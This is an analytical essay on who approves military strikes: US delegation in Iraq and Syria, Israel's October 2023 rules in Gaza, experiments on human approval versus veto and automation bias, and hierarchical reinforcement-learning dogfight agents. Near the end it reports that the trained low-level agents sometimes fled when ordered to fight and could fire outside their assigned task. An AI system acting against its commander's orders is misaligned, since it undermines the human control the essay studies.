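After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force moved the decision to fire from their crews to a controller. Two later changes moved decisions down the chain of command, and neither needed a new weapon. In the air campaign against the Islamic State, American commanders moved strike approval from a headquarters in Florida to officers in Iraq and then to advisers near the front. Israel made a larger change in October 2023, when it let mid-ranking officers approve strikes in Gaza that might kill up to 20 civilians.

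### Approval by expected deaths

Before a planned air strike, staff estimate how many civilians it may kill, and their estimate helps determine who can approve it. According to a Defense Department manual quoted in The Cipher Brief, riskier strikes go to senior commanders because they probably understand the wider campaign better, so they can judge what the attack would achieve, and because they have more resources for extra precautions.

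A headquarters can change such a system in two ways, shown here with invented limits.

| Expected civilian deaths | Original rule | Rank lowered | Ceiling raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Colonel approves | Colonel approves | Colonel approves |
| 1–5 | General approves | Colonel approves | General approves |
| 6–20 | Nobody may approve | Nobody may approve | General approves |

Lowering the rank required to approve a strike gives the colonel decisions that used to go to the general, but the official limit on civilian deaths stays the same. Raising that limit permits strikes that nobody could approve under the original rule. Either way, the limit only restricts who may approve a strike. The law of armed conflict still requires the officer to judge, for each strike, that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the military gain.

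Every version of the table also depends on the staff's estimate. If the staff expect three deaths but 30 people are sheltering in the basement, the strike goes to the wrong officer, who may approve it in good faith.

### From Tampa to the front line

In late 2015 Central Command began letting commanders in Iraq approve strikes that put civilians at risk. According to Vanden Brook's *Pentagon acknowledges riskier airstrikes, more civilian casualties*, they had sought this authority because a target such as a senior militant in a car could disappear while they waited for approval. Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who led the campaign, now made some of these decisions, and lower-ranking officers made others. Who approved a strike depended on how many civilians were at risk, the military spokesman Colonel Steve Warren told Military Times (2016). Central Command's headquarters in Tampa still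 decided on the riskiest strikes.

Headquarters also delegated by type of target. In Warren's example, once senior officers had seen enough requests to bomb oil trucks, they could tell commanders in Iraq that they no longer needed to ask. This saves time, but it assumes the next truck will be in much the same surroundings as the earlier ones.

It is less clear whether the limit on expected civilian casualties also rose. A senior official told USA Today's Vanden Brook that in the areas of heaviest fighting, officers could approve a strike likely to kill or wound 10 civilians if the target was important enough. The newspaper reported that new rules allowed more civilian casualties, but the Pentagon replied that its targeting standards had not changed.

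In December 2016, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, MacFarland's successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, moved strike authority down the chain again. Until then, requests had gone through a strike cell, a control room where staff check the intelligence and choose a weapon before an officer approves the attack. Under Townsend's directive and a later one, American advisers with Iraqi brigades could arrange strikes more directly. A reporter watched one adviser, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, take a call from an Iraqi general whose troops were under mortar fire and phone another forward base to have the mortar found and destroyed (Military Times, 2017). Before the change, Browning said, the request would have gone "through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad".

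Officials described the change inconsistently. Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed* reported that the coalition's spokesman confirmed the coalition had adjusted the rules of engagement, while a Pentagon spokesman said nobody had loosened them. Both statements could be accurate if the coalition's spokesman meant who approved a strike and the Pentagon's meant how much civilian harm was acceptable.

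Several people could veto a strike that went through a cell. Brigadier General Rick Uribe, who approved strikes in much of Iraq, told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that Iraqi officials also had to agree after a coalition commander approved a strike, and that they had sometimes refused. The controller directing the aircraft could still cancel or redirect the attack if, for example, a stranger walked into view. This last veto did not always prevent unintended deaths. U.S. Central Command's *First Impression Report* (2022), a declassified record, describes a November 2016 strike on two armed men in Mosul. A third man entered the target area after the weapon was released and died with them. Officers later judged that he was also a lawful target.

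Human Rights Watch suspected that the shorter approval process was causing deaths. On 17 March 2017 an American bomb had brought down a building in Mosul's al-Jadidah district, killing at least 105 civilians. The group's Washington director said there were now fewer American "eyes on the target".

However, a strike cell did approve that attack. Isler (2017), in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, reconstructed the sequence for the coalition. Iraqi soldiers saw two snipers on the second floor and asked for a strike. Two levels of Iraqi command agreed and passed the request to the cell in Erbil. The officer with engagement authority there chose a 500-pound bomb with a delayed fuse, expecting it to damage only that floor. Later analysis indicated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than a fifth of the building. But the bomb set off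 explosives that Islamic State fighters had stored there, and the building collapsed, killing 101 people sheltering below and four next door.

Isler found that the officer had followed the rules and could not have known about the civilians. According to Time, Townsend said the decision took minutes, in a "battlefield emergency", with no time for an independent check. Another general in the chain would have had the same reports from the Iraqi observers, much as the commander in Bahrain in 1988 had only what Vincennes reported. More time to watch the building might have helped, although the Iraqis had already watched it for three days without seeing anyone go in.

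### Talon Anvil

Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that chose targets in Syria, avoided much of this vetting. The highest-ranking enlisted Delta Force soldier on duty, often a sergeant first class, could order a strike, according to The Week's summary of a New York Times investigation.

The cell relied on rules for self-defence, which require less approval because troops under attack can't wait for a board of officers to meet. The rules can also cover partner forces. In one declassified record from U.S. Central Command (2022), a surveillance aircraft spotted armed men under a building's overhang in Mosul, and the attack went ahead as "collective self-defense". Planned strikes took much longer to approve. Intelligence staff prepared one such target, an Islamic State headquarters, and presented it at a commanding general's board in January 2017 (U.S. Central Command, *CIVCAS Credibility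 Assessment Report*, 2022).

The self-defence route is weak because the people who want to strike also decide whether it applies. Talon Anvil's members reportedly labelled almost all their strikes defensive, and officials said they did so even when the targets were far from the fighting (Stars and Stripes, 2021). *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2023) criticises the same practice in certain American targeting units, which used claims of urgency to get around limits that senior commanders and civilian officials had set. A sergeant could thus make decisions that the written rules reserved for a general, without any change to those rules.

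Other people did object. Pilots refused to bomb targets they thought questionable, senior CIA officers complained to special operations leaders, and Air Force analysts argued with the cell. Some of the cell's members apparently turned drone cameras away after launch to avoid recording civilian deaths.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, told The New York Times that the civilian casualty rate in Syria rose significantly in every year that Talon Anvil operated, and was 10 times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. The rate is worrying, but Syria's city battles differed from much of the fighting in Afghanistan, and the figure does not show how many civilian deaths resulted from the cell's use of the self-defence rules.

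The New York Times reported that Talon Anvil also ordered a 2019 bombing in Syria that killed dozens of civilians, and that the military hid the strike from the public. General Michael Garrett reviewed the strike for the Pentagon and concluded in 2022 that nobody had broken the rules of engagement or the law of war, but he criticised how commanders had reported and investigated it.

A separate review by the research organisation RAND of the 2017 battle for Raqqa, the Islamic State's Syrian capital, also found that American forces had followed the law of war. It identified causes of civilian harm that had little to do with who approved a strike. Encirclement trapped civilians in the city, and having few infantry on the ground made it hard for American forces to learn where people were sheltering, Military Times (2022) reported. The Pentagon said it would use the findings in a plan Defense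 Secretary Lloyd Austin had ordered to reduce civilian harm, according to KTVZ.

### What the October 2023 order allowed

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked southern Israel, the Israeli military leadership changed who could approve strikes in Gaza and how many civilians those strikes could endanger. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is the fullest account, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and on dozens of military records.

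Israel's protocols have four levels of risk, which allow for no civilian deaths, up to five, up to 10 or up to 20. The order made the highest level standard. It also let officers attack the lowest-ranking fighters, including at home with their families, whereas earlier campaigns had focused on senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers.

| Date | What the rules allowed |
|---|---|
| Earlier Gaza wars | Many strikes only if officers expected no civilian harm; sometimes up to five deaths, rarely 10 or more |
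| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike |
| 8 October | All strikes together could endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | No daily limit |
| 5 November | Officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission extended to nearly all strikes endangering more than 10, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders |

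Mid-ranking officers still needed a senior commander's approval to strike near a school, clinic or similar site, but senior commanders regularly gave it. Senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, also approved a few attacks on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians.

Israeli officials described the 500-a-day figure as a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, thought mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota.

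The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said its forces had consistently acted lawfully. It argued that the conflict was hardly comparable with others because of the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and the way Hamas fighters hid among civilians. A senior officer said Israel's leaders had believed the country's existence was at stake.

### How officers checked a target

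The air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. Intelligence officers then relied more on software to find new ones. One common method compared the location of a suspect's phone with the owner's home address. If the two roughly matched, the system recorded the phone's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them to decide whether they had found a militant.

Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after hearing them talk about their role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers told Kingsley that other units required only that the person's name appear in a database called Lavender. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

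The best-known figure for review time comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in 2024. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives the reported time as about 20 seconds per Lavender recommendation. The Israeli military called the figures in Abraham's report "baseless in fact" and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, meant to help analysts, not replace them. Without records of individual decisions, outsiders can't establish how common such short reviews were. Kingsley's interviews support the broader claim that checking varied greatly between units.

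Officers estimated the number of nearby civilians in a separate step, and much of the evidence of error concerns these estimates. In the most careful cases, officers hacked a target's phone to hear who else was there, or spent more than an hour tracing the phones of a building's residents. More often they used a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels. If phone use suggested that 80 per cent of a sector's people had left, for example, officers assumed that 80 per cent of each building's residents had left.

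On 16 November 2023 Israel struck what it said was a tunnel in the Zeitoun neighbourhood and hit the Malaka family's house. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. Assuming four-fifths of them had left, the model would have predicted that about three remained. Two survivors said that 52 people were inside because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 died. The estimate of three would have been within even the five-death limit that officers sometimes used in earlier wars, so that stricter limit alone would not have stopped the strike.

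The estimates could also be out of date. When the air force attacked a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad that month, officers had last checked the target's location and companions seven hours earlier. The strike killed two women, and the money changer was no longer there.

### Authority, thresholds and checking

Giving lower-ranking officers more authority, accepting more civilian deaths and checking targets less carefully can all raise the death toll, but they should show up differently in the records. If colonels start approving strikes that once went to generals, and judge them just as strictly, there would probably be more strikes because requests no longer wait, but the deaths per strike would stay about the same. Accepting more civilian deaths would lead to strikes with higher estimates of civilian deaths beforehand. Checking targets less carefully would create a gap between those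 estimates and the actual deaths.

This comparison requires an estimate and a reliable death count for each strike. Eleven Israeli officers involved in choosing targets said the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in reviews after a strike. American figures have been disputed too. By March 2017 the coalition had acknowledged 220 civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, while the monitoring group Airwars estimated 2,700 deaths.

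The American changes also coincided with other shifts in the war. The coalition released more than 7,000 weapons in January and February 2017, the most in any two months of the campaign, as Iraqi troops fought their way into the crowded western half of Mosul. Hal Brands, a former Pentagon adviser, blamed the rise in violence around Mosul and Raqqa on a combination of relaxed rules, urban fighting and the Islamic State's brutality, according to CSBA's *Pentagon Defends Targeting as Reports of Civilian Death Tolls Rise*. Townsend said the December rules were not the cause (The Washington Times, 2017). The published figures are not enough to settle the disagreement.

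In Gaza, the order of 7 October changed both the rank required to approve a strike and the threshold for expected civilian deaths, so comparing strikes before and after it cannot separate the two effects. Airwars recorded 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people that October, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had documented elsewhere. Some of those strikes may have gone ahead because officers accepted many expected deaths, and others because they expected few and were wrong. Heavy bombs made both problems worse, and 90 per cent of the munitions Israel dropped in the war's first two weeks weighed 1,000 or 2,000 pounds.

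Individual cases are a little more informative. Senior leaders approved the attack on the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari knowing the danger, so delegation cannot explain it. Airwars estimated that the attack killed at least 125 other people. The Malaka and money-changer strikes resulted from inadequate checking. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven aid workers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the military dismissed two officers for mishandling critical information and breaking its rules of engagement, so a looser threshold does not explain those deaths either.

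There is weaker evidence that moving approval to junior officers did harm by itself. Senior commanders regularly approved strikes near schools and clinics, so they would probably have approved many of the strikes that junior officers did. But they could not have reviewed the use of nearly 30,000 munitions in seven weeks with much care. Requiring their approval would have slowed the bombing, and the delay might have saved more lives than their judgement.

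### The argument that a final yes comes too late

An officer who approves or rejects a target from a list has no say in how the list was made. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that it is already "far too late" when software prompts an officer to approve or reject a strike. By then the software may have ranked the targets and positioned the forces, leaving the officer with few real choices. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that made the software attractive.

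Their remedy is to build the commander's intent into the software from the start. They picture its behaviour as a spectrum. Slow components, such as the mission's purpose and policy limits, hardly change during an operation, while fast ones are reactions to new events. A weighting function would preserve the slow components and strengthen or dampen the fast ones as circumstances change. A drone might then be allowed to change its route every second but not to look for a different kind of target.

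The proposal is still far from testable. Annett and Giordano don't explain how to measure a targeting system's behaviour as a spectrum, and they use the same symbol for the system's final behaviour in the text and for its supervisory constraints in a caption. It is also hard to see how a rule such as "no more than five civilian deaths" would become a weight on fast or slow behaviour, when programmers could more simply write it as the fixed limit it is.

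A year earlier, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) wanted immediate human evaluation and approval whenever a system designated or engaged a target. They accepted that this would cause delay, and argued that only people could judge whether civilian harm was proportionate. Their 2026 article does not explain why it would now be safe to encode that judgement in advance.

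Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends leaving the decision to fire to a person, at least in close ground combat. As a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. The fire hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software might have spotted a contradiction in those reports, but would still want a person to decide, because a machine cannot judge what someone in a ruined street intends to do. The incident also supports part of Annett and Giordano's case, because all the information Ramos had by the time of the decision supported the same mistake.

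The Cove's article argues for strengthening the final check instead. It describes an officer who has 90 seconds, including 30 for legal advice, to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's software. Its proposals include having the operator read out where the data came from, having the legal adviser ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the software, and requiring a second officer's approval above a set level of risk. These steps would make it harder to approve a recommendation without scrutiny, but they may not fit into 90 seconds, and a second officer looking at the same screen could easily repeat the first one's error.

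Commanders can set limits in the software and still leave the final decision to a person. But software that encodes a commander's intent also reproduces any faults in that intent or in the data it uses. Software applying the order of 7 October would have allowed up to 20 deaths in each strike, and with estimates from the phone-based model, it would have cleared the Malaka house as nearly empty. Some of the pilots working with Talon Anvil refused questionable targets on their own initiative, which the software would not have done.

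## Experiments on people who approve or veto a machine's choices

Since about 2000, psychologists and engineers have tested how carefully people check a machine's choices when they must approve them or can only veto them. They call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception", which are steps five and six of a widely used ten-step scale of automation.

### Approval against veto

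Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated drones by manual control, approval or veto. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed this work in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* and concluded that people performed best and understood the situation best with approval. Their review counts a second experiment by Ruff's group, in 2004, as further support for approval, but Cummings and Mitchell write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that it found no difference.

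Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with 12 people, including students, officer trainees and serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, using one of four versions of the software. In three versions, the person had to arm and fire the weapons, with varying amounts of help in planning. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired them after giving the person up to 30 seconds to veto. Chat messages occasionally cancelled a target, and the researchers counted how often a drone destroyed a cancelled target anyway.

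In the busier of two half-hour sessions, the 12 people let their drones destroy seven wrong targets, compared with one in the quieter session. Each person nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quiet one. That is roughly one wrong attack for every five chances in the busy session and one for every 24 in the quiet one.

The evidence comparing approval with veto is much weaker. People with a veto scored highest on questions about what was happening, but they destroyed more wrong targets than people who had planning aids and fired the weapons themselves, as did people with the most basic manual version. The differences between versions were not statistically significant, though a real difference would have been hard to detect with only three people using each version. A fuller report on the work, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times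 through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), describes the veto version as the best on several measures but with more friendly targets destroyed by mistake.

Cummings and Mitchell thought their results conflicted with Ruff's, because the version they considered closest to approval produced the worst scores. But the computer in that version predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, rather than asking for permission to fire. People became so absorbed in fixing future problems that they neglected current ones. This is good evidence against that planning aid, but we can learn little from it about approving shots.

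Cummings had earlier tested a computer aid for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles and found that more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. The 2007 review also cites laboratory work by Cummings showing that people are likely to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable.

### Pilots who had to say yes

People who must approve a machine's action may not check it first. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the cockpit automation was about to carry it out wrongly. The pilots could refuse the proposed action but often missed the problem and let the action go ahead, especially when short of time.

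The pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. On some aircraft, for example, entering a new runway also deletes the altitude restrictions for the approach, and pilots often do not check for this (Olson, 2001, *Risks of Cockpit Automation*). In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still failed to notice it among the other numbers.

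Pilots like having to approve the automation's actions, and most of the 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* gave control as their main reason. But their preference shifted towards a veto when time was short or workload was high. The pilots Olson and Sarter tested were worst at spotting problems in those conditions, so a veto would probably have caught few problems.

### More drones, better machines

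The number of drones one person can supervise depends on what the person still has to do. The 2007 review cites an estimate of two drones for someone handling both navigation and sensors with reliable automation, and about five for attacks on air defences. In another experiment, people managed up to 12 Tomahawks, which flew and navigated by themselves. These figures mostly measure whether people can keep up with the work, which is easier than catching the machine's mistakes.

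Workload can also rise while the number of drones stays the same. Cummings and Mitchell's participants always had four, but the busy session had 13 unexpected events instead of seven. One overloaded participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six. Ignoring some drones worked better here, but it would be much riskier with a veto, because the neglected drones would keep firing.

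People can also get used to accepting a reliable machine's proposals. The 2007 review describes this happening in an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, in which participants approved or rejected "usually correct proposals" for attacks by four, six or eight armed drones. With more automation, participants attacked more things that were not targets. Dunlap's group limited its final design to four drones.

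Lyell and Coiera reviewed experiments of this kind in 2016 and found that people made more such errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better machine can still reduce the total number of mistakes because it makes fewer itself. But a commander should not assume that a supervisor who caught half of an old system's errors will catch half of its replacement's.

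### Following bad advice

Researchers use the term automation bias for this tendency to rely too much on a machine. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

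People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a little knowledge making people overconfident. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because half the recommendations were correct.

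Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI contradicted their first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the survey group in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. In a statistical model, the estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group.

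The cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of the rounds in which the AI contradicted them, almost the same as the public's 45 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets resisted bad advice, but they did not test this. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were more common. The cadets were not yet officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The supposed AI only gave a recommendation, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an officer would treat a current language model that can answer questions and argue for its recommendation.

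Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. This should worry anyone who buys military software, because a manufacturer's unfounded assurance might sway cadets just as easily.

Participants deferred to the machine far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which reports two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at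 random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The participants knew that the robot could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Still, "overtrust" is a little harsh. The researchers did not tell them whether their earlier answers had been correct, so they could not easily discover that the robot's advice was worthless. Those who deferred to the robot had been only about 50 per cent confident in their first answer. If they believed it was good at processing images, following its advice was not unreasonable.

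The big gap between these results and the cadets' probably has a lot to do with what participants could check. Kahn and colleagues' participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' had only a fading memory of a symbol. A drone supervisor who sees a blurred picture and a label is closer to Holbrook and colleagues' participants.

People may also be more sceptical when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military dilemmas, none of the participants with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These self-reports are weaker evidence than how often people change their answers. Someone could also distrust a machine's advice on whether an attack is justified but accept its classification of the people in the picture as soldiers.

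### A thousand recommendations

Even a fairly good supervisor can veto more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Suppose software recommends 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrong, and the supervisor vetoes half of the wrong ones and 3 per cent of the right ones. The supervisor then stops 10 wrong attacks and about 29 right ones, and lets 10 wrong ones through.

The supervisor has halved the number of wrong attacks, but about three in four vetoes were mistakes. The vetoes are still worthwhile if a wrong attack does more than about three times as much harm as losing a right one, though a commander who reviewed only the vetoes might well tell the supervisor to interfere less. It is easy to believe a wrong attack is that much worse when it bombs a family's house and a mistaken veto lets a truck get away. This is much less clear for a ship under missile attack, where vetoing one correct interception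 could sink the ship.

If the software improves until only two recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, a supervisor with the same habits will stop one wrong attack and about 30 right ones. The software is much safer, but the supervisor now stops 10 times as many right attacks for each wrong one as before.

So far the supervisor has answered every time, which makes approval and veto equivalent. Suppose instead that the supervisor of the original software is busy and leaves one case in 10 unanswered, at the same rate for right and wrong recommendations.

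| Supervisor | Wrong attacks carried out | Right attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers every case | 10 | 29 |
| Misses one in 10, approval | 9 | 124 |
| Misses one in 10, veto | 11 | 26 |

Approval prevents two more wrong attacks than veto does, and loses 98 more right ones.

### What might make supervision better

Software could force a delay before the supervisor answers. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which prompts to think analytically reduced overtrust in AI. They suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. But their own participants could study the image without a time limit and answered before hearing from the robot, and most still deferred to it. A delay is most likely to help when the supervisor has something to check in the meantime, but against an incoming missile it could use up all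 the time available for a veto.

Showing the software's reasons on screen can help or hurt. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs get people to verify the output independently. Simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots, so training does not remove the need for a clear display. Someone reviewing a suspected missile launcher would probably find the original image and the time it was taken more useful than a paragraph explaining the software's confidence.

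A second reviewer helps only if the two people make different mistakes. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, an equally good and fully independent reviewer would cut the wrong attacks from 10 to five, but the pair would also stop about 58 right attacks. Two people who rely on the same kind of equipment may miss the same errors, as the Patriot units in Iraq did. It would be better to give the second reviewer a different source of information, such as another type of radar or a human observer.

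Commanders could also plant errors among the genuine recommendations. Adding 80 known mistakes to the original 1,000 recommendations would raise the share that are wrong from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent, giving the supervisor more reason to look for them. Commanders would also learn how many of the planted errors the supervisor catches, which is hard to measure in combat. Lyell and Coiera found that people were less complacent when the automation's accuracy varied, which indirectly supports this approach. A real weapon might attack a planted target that the supervisor missed, so this is safer in a simulator.

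Giving each person fewer cases has more direct support from Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, where wrong attacks rose sharply with workload, but it requires more officers. At 20 seconds each, the disputed review time reported from Gaza, one officer could handle 180 recommendations an hour. Reviewing the same number at two minutes each would take six officers. A commander without six officers could instead reduce the number of cases by narrowing the area or the types of target that the software may propose.

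Too little work is also a problem, as it was for Patriot crews. Olson writes that people generally perform best under a moderate load. Extra staff could share the work in a sudden rush, but each would have even less to do for the rest of the day.

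## Trained air-combat agents under a commander

A learned agent is software whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Swiss researchers have trained such agents to fly and fire in simulated dogfights under a "commander" that is also a learned agent. Air forces have let AI fly a real fighter and launched missiles from uncrewed jets. Someone still has to be able to stop a shot, and when the subordinate is a learned agent, it matters whether its training rewards behaviour that keeps the veto working.

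### A commander that learns to assign tasks

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to earn more. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. A single policy for a whole air battle is hard to learn because it has to move the rudder many times a second and also decide which fights to enter. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the job between a high-level policy, which picks a task from a short list, and a low-level policy, which carries it out for a limited time.

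The Swiss work comes from IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, and Armasuisse, the government's defence procurement agency. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) used aircraft that moved in two dimensions. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) added the third dimension and a realistic flight model of two American jets, the F-16 and the older, slower A-4.

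In the three-dimensional version, the commander gives each aircraft one of three tasks. "Attack" means destroying an enemy aircraft, "engage" means getting into position behind one, and "defend" means keeping away. Researchers call such a task an option, and define it by the situations in which it can start, the low-level policy it runs, and the condition that ends it.

Suppose two F-16s and an A-4 meet three opponents. For the first F-16, the commander receives information about that aircraft, its two closest opponents and its nearest friendly aircraft, and picks "attack". At every step, the attack policy then sets the jet's ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle, and decides whether to fire the cannon. It stays in control for at most 15 steps, or less if an aircraft is lost. The commander then receives updated information and may switch the F-16 to "defend". The commander chooses separately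 for each of the other two aircraft.

### Results in the simulator

Selmonaj and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated battles at each team size. They also tested a single policy that had to do everything without a commander.

| Aircraft on each side | Won with commander | Lost with commander | Won by single policy | Lost by single policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 7% | 0% | 98% |
| 5 | 87% | 9% | 0% | 95% |
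| 10 | 83% | 11% | 0% | 94% |

The opponents also had trained low-level policies, but drew their tasks at random, with "attack" drawn 70 per cent of the time. The win rates therefore measure how much better learned task choices are than random ones, not how the agents would do against a good human squadron. The single policy also didn't get the gradual training that the low-level policies had, so its collapse may not be due only to the lack of a commander.

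Results in two dimensions were more modest. In 2023 the commander helped small teams, but larger battles tended to end in draws, with about as many losses as wins. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the commander tell each aircraft either to escape or which of its two nearest opponents to attack. Its team won 63.7 per cent of three-against-three battles and lost 16.2 per cent. When the commander could only say "fight" or "escape", and a fighting aircraft attacked the nearest opponent, wins fell to 53.5 per cent, so letting the commander choose targets helped, at least in this simulator. Showing the commander a third opponent reduced wins to 48.2 per cent.

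The same researchers tried a harsher penalty for friendly fire that applied to the victim as well as the shooter. Friendly kills fell, but the aircraft became more cautious and more battles ended in draws, so the researchers returned to the original scoring. They said that accepting some risk of friendly fire could still improve combat performance. This is a reasonable choice in a simulator, but an air force that made it would be deciding how many of its own pilots it was prepared to shoot down, and few commanders would ever read the code containing that decision.

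### The commander picks the task, and the shot is decided below

Despite its name, the learned commander never decides whether to fire. In all three versions of the system, the low-level policy issues the firing command. Selmonaj and colleagues explained in 2023 that individual units have to make decisions such as "fire/duck" themselves, with very little delay.

The commander also cannot order an aircraft to hold fire. In the two-dimensional simulator, an aircraft told to escape can still shoot opponents down, although it gets no reward for doing so. In the three-dimensional one, the "engage" and "defend" policies can also fire, but a small penalty for each shot discourages it. These aircraft have only a tendency not to fire, whereas weapons hold is a rule that a Patriot crew must follow.

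Selmonaj and colleagues noticed that aircraft flown by the low-level policies sometimes fled when ordered to fight, for example when their side heavily outnumbered the opponents. They considered this a possible failure because only the commander should decide when to flee, and they suspected the cause was too little training in lopsided battles.

The commander can change an aircraft's task between options but can't veto a shot during one. The three-dimensional simulator advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, so if the low-level policy acts once per step, an option lasts at most 0.15 seconds. Software can make decisions at that pace, but a human commander would need options lasting many seconds, and the low-level policy could fire repeatedly during each one.

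Designers could give the commander a veto by adding a "hold fire" task, or by putting a switch between the policy's firing command and the gun. The switch would be the better safeguard because it would work whatever the policy had learned.

The top level of the hierarchy can also make the firing decision. In *BVR Sim*, an open simulator for long-range missile combat (Sun and Tan, 2026), the learned policy chooses a heading, an altitude, a speed and whether to fire, typically every 0.4 seconds. Ordinary flight-control software flies the aircraft, and when the policy chooses to fire, other code in the simulator picks an eligible target and a weapon. A person in the policy's role would approve a shot without choosing its target, which falls short of engagement authority over a particular target.

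### The X-62A and its safety pilots

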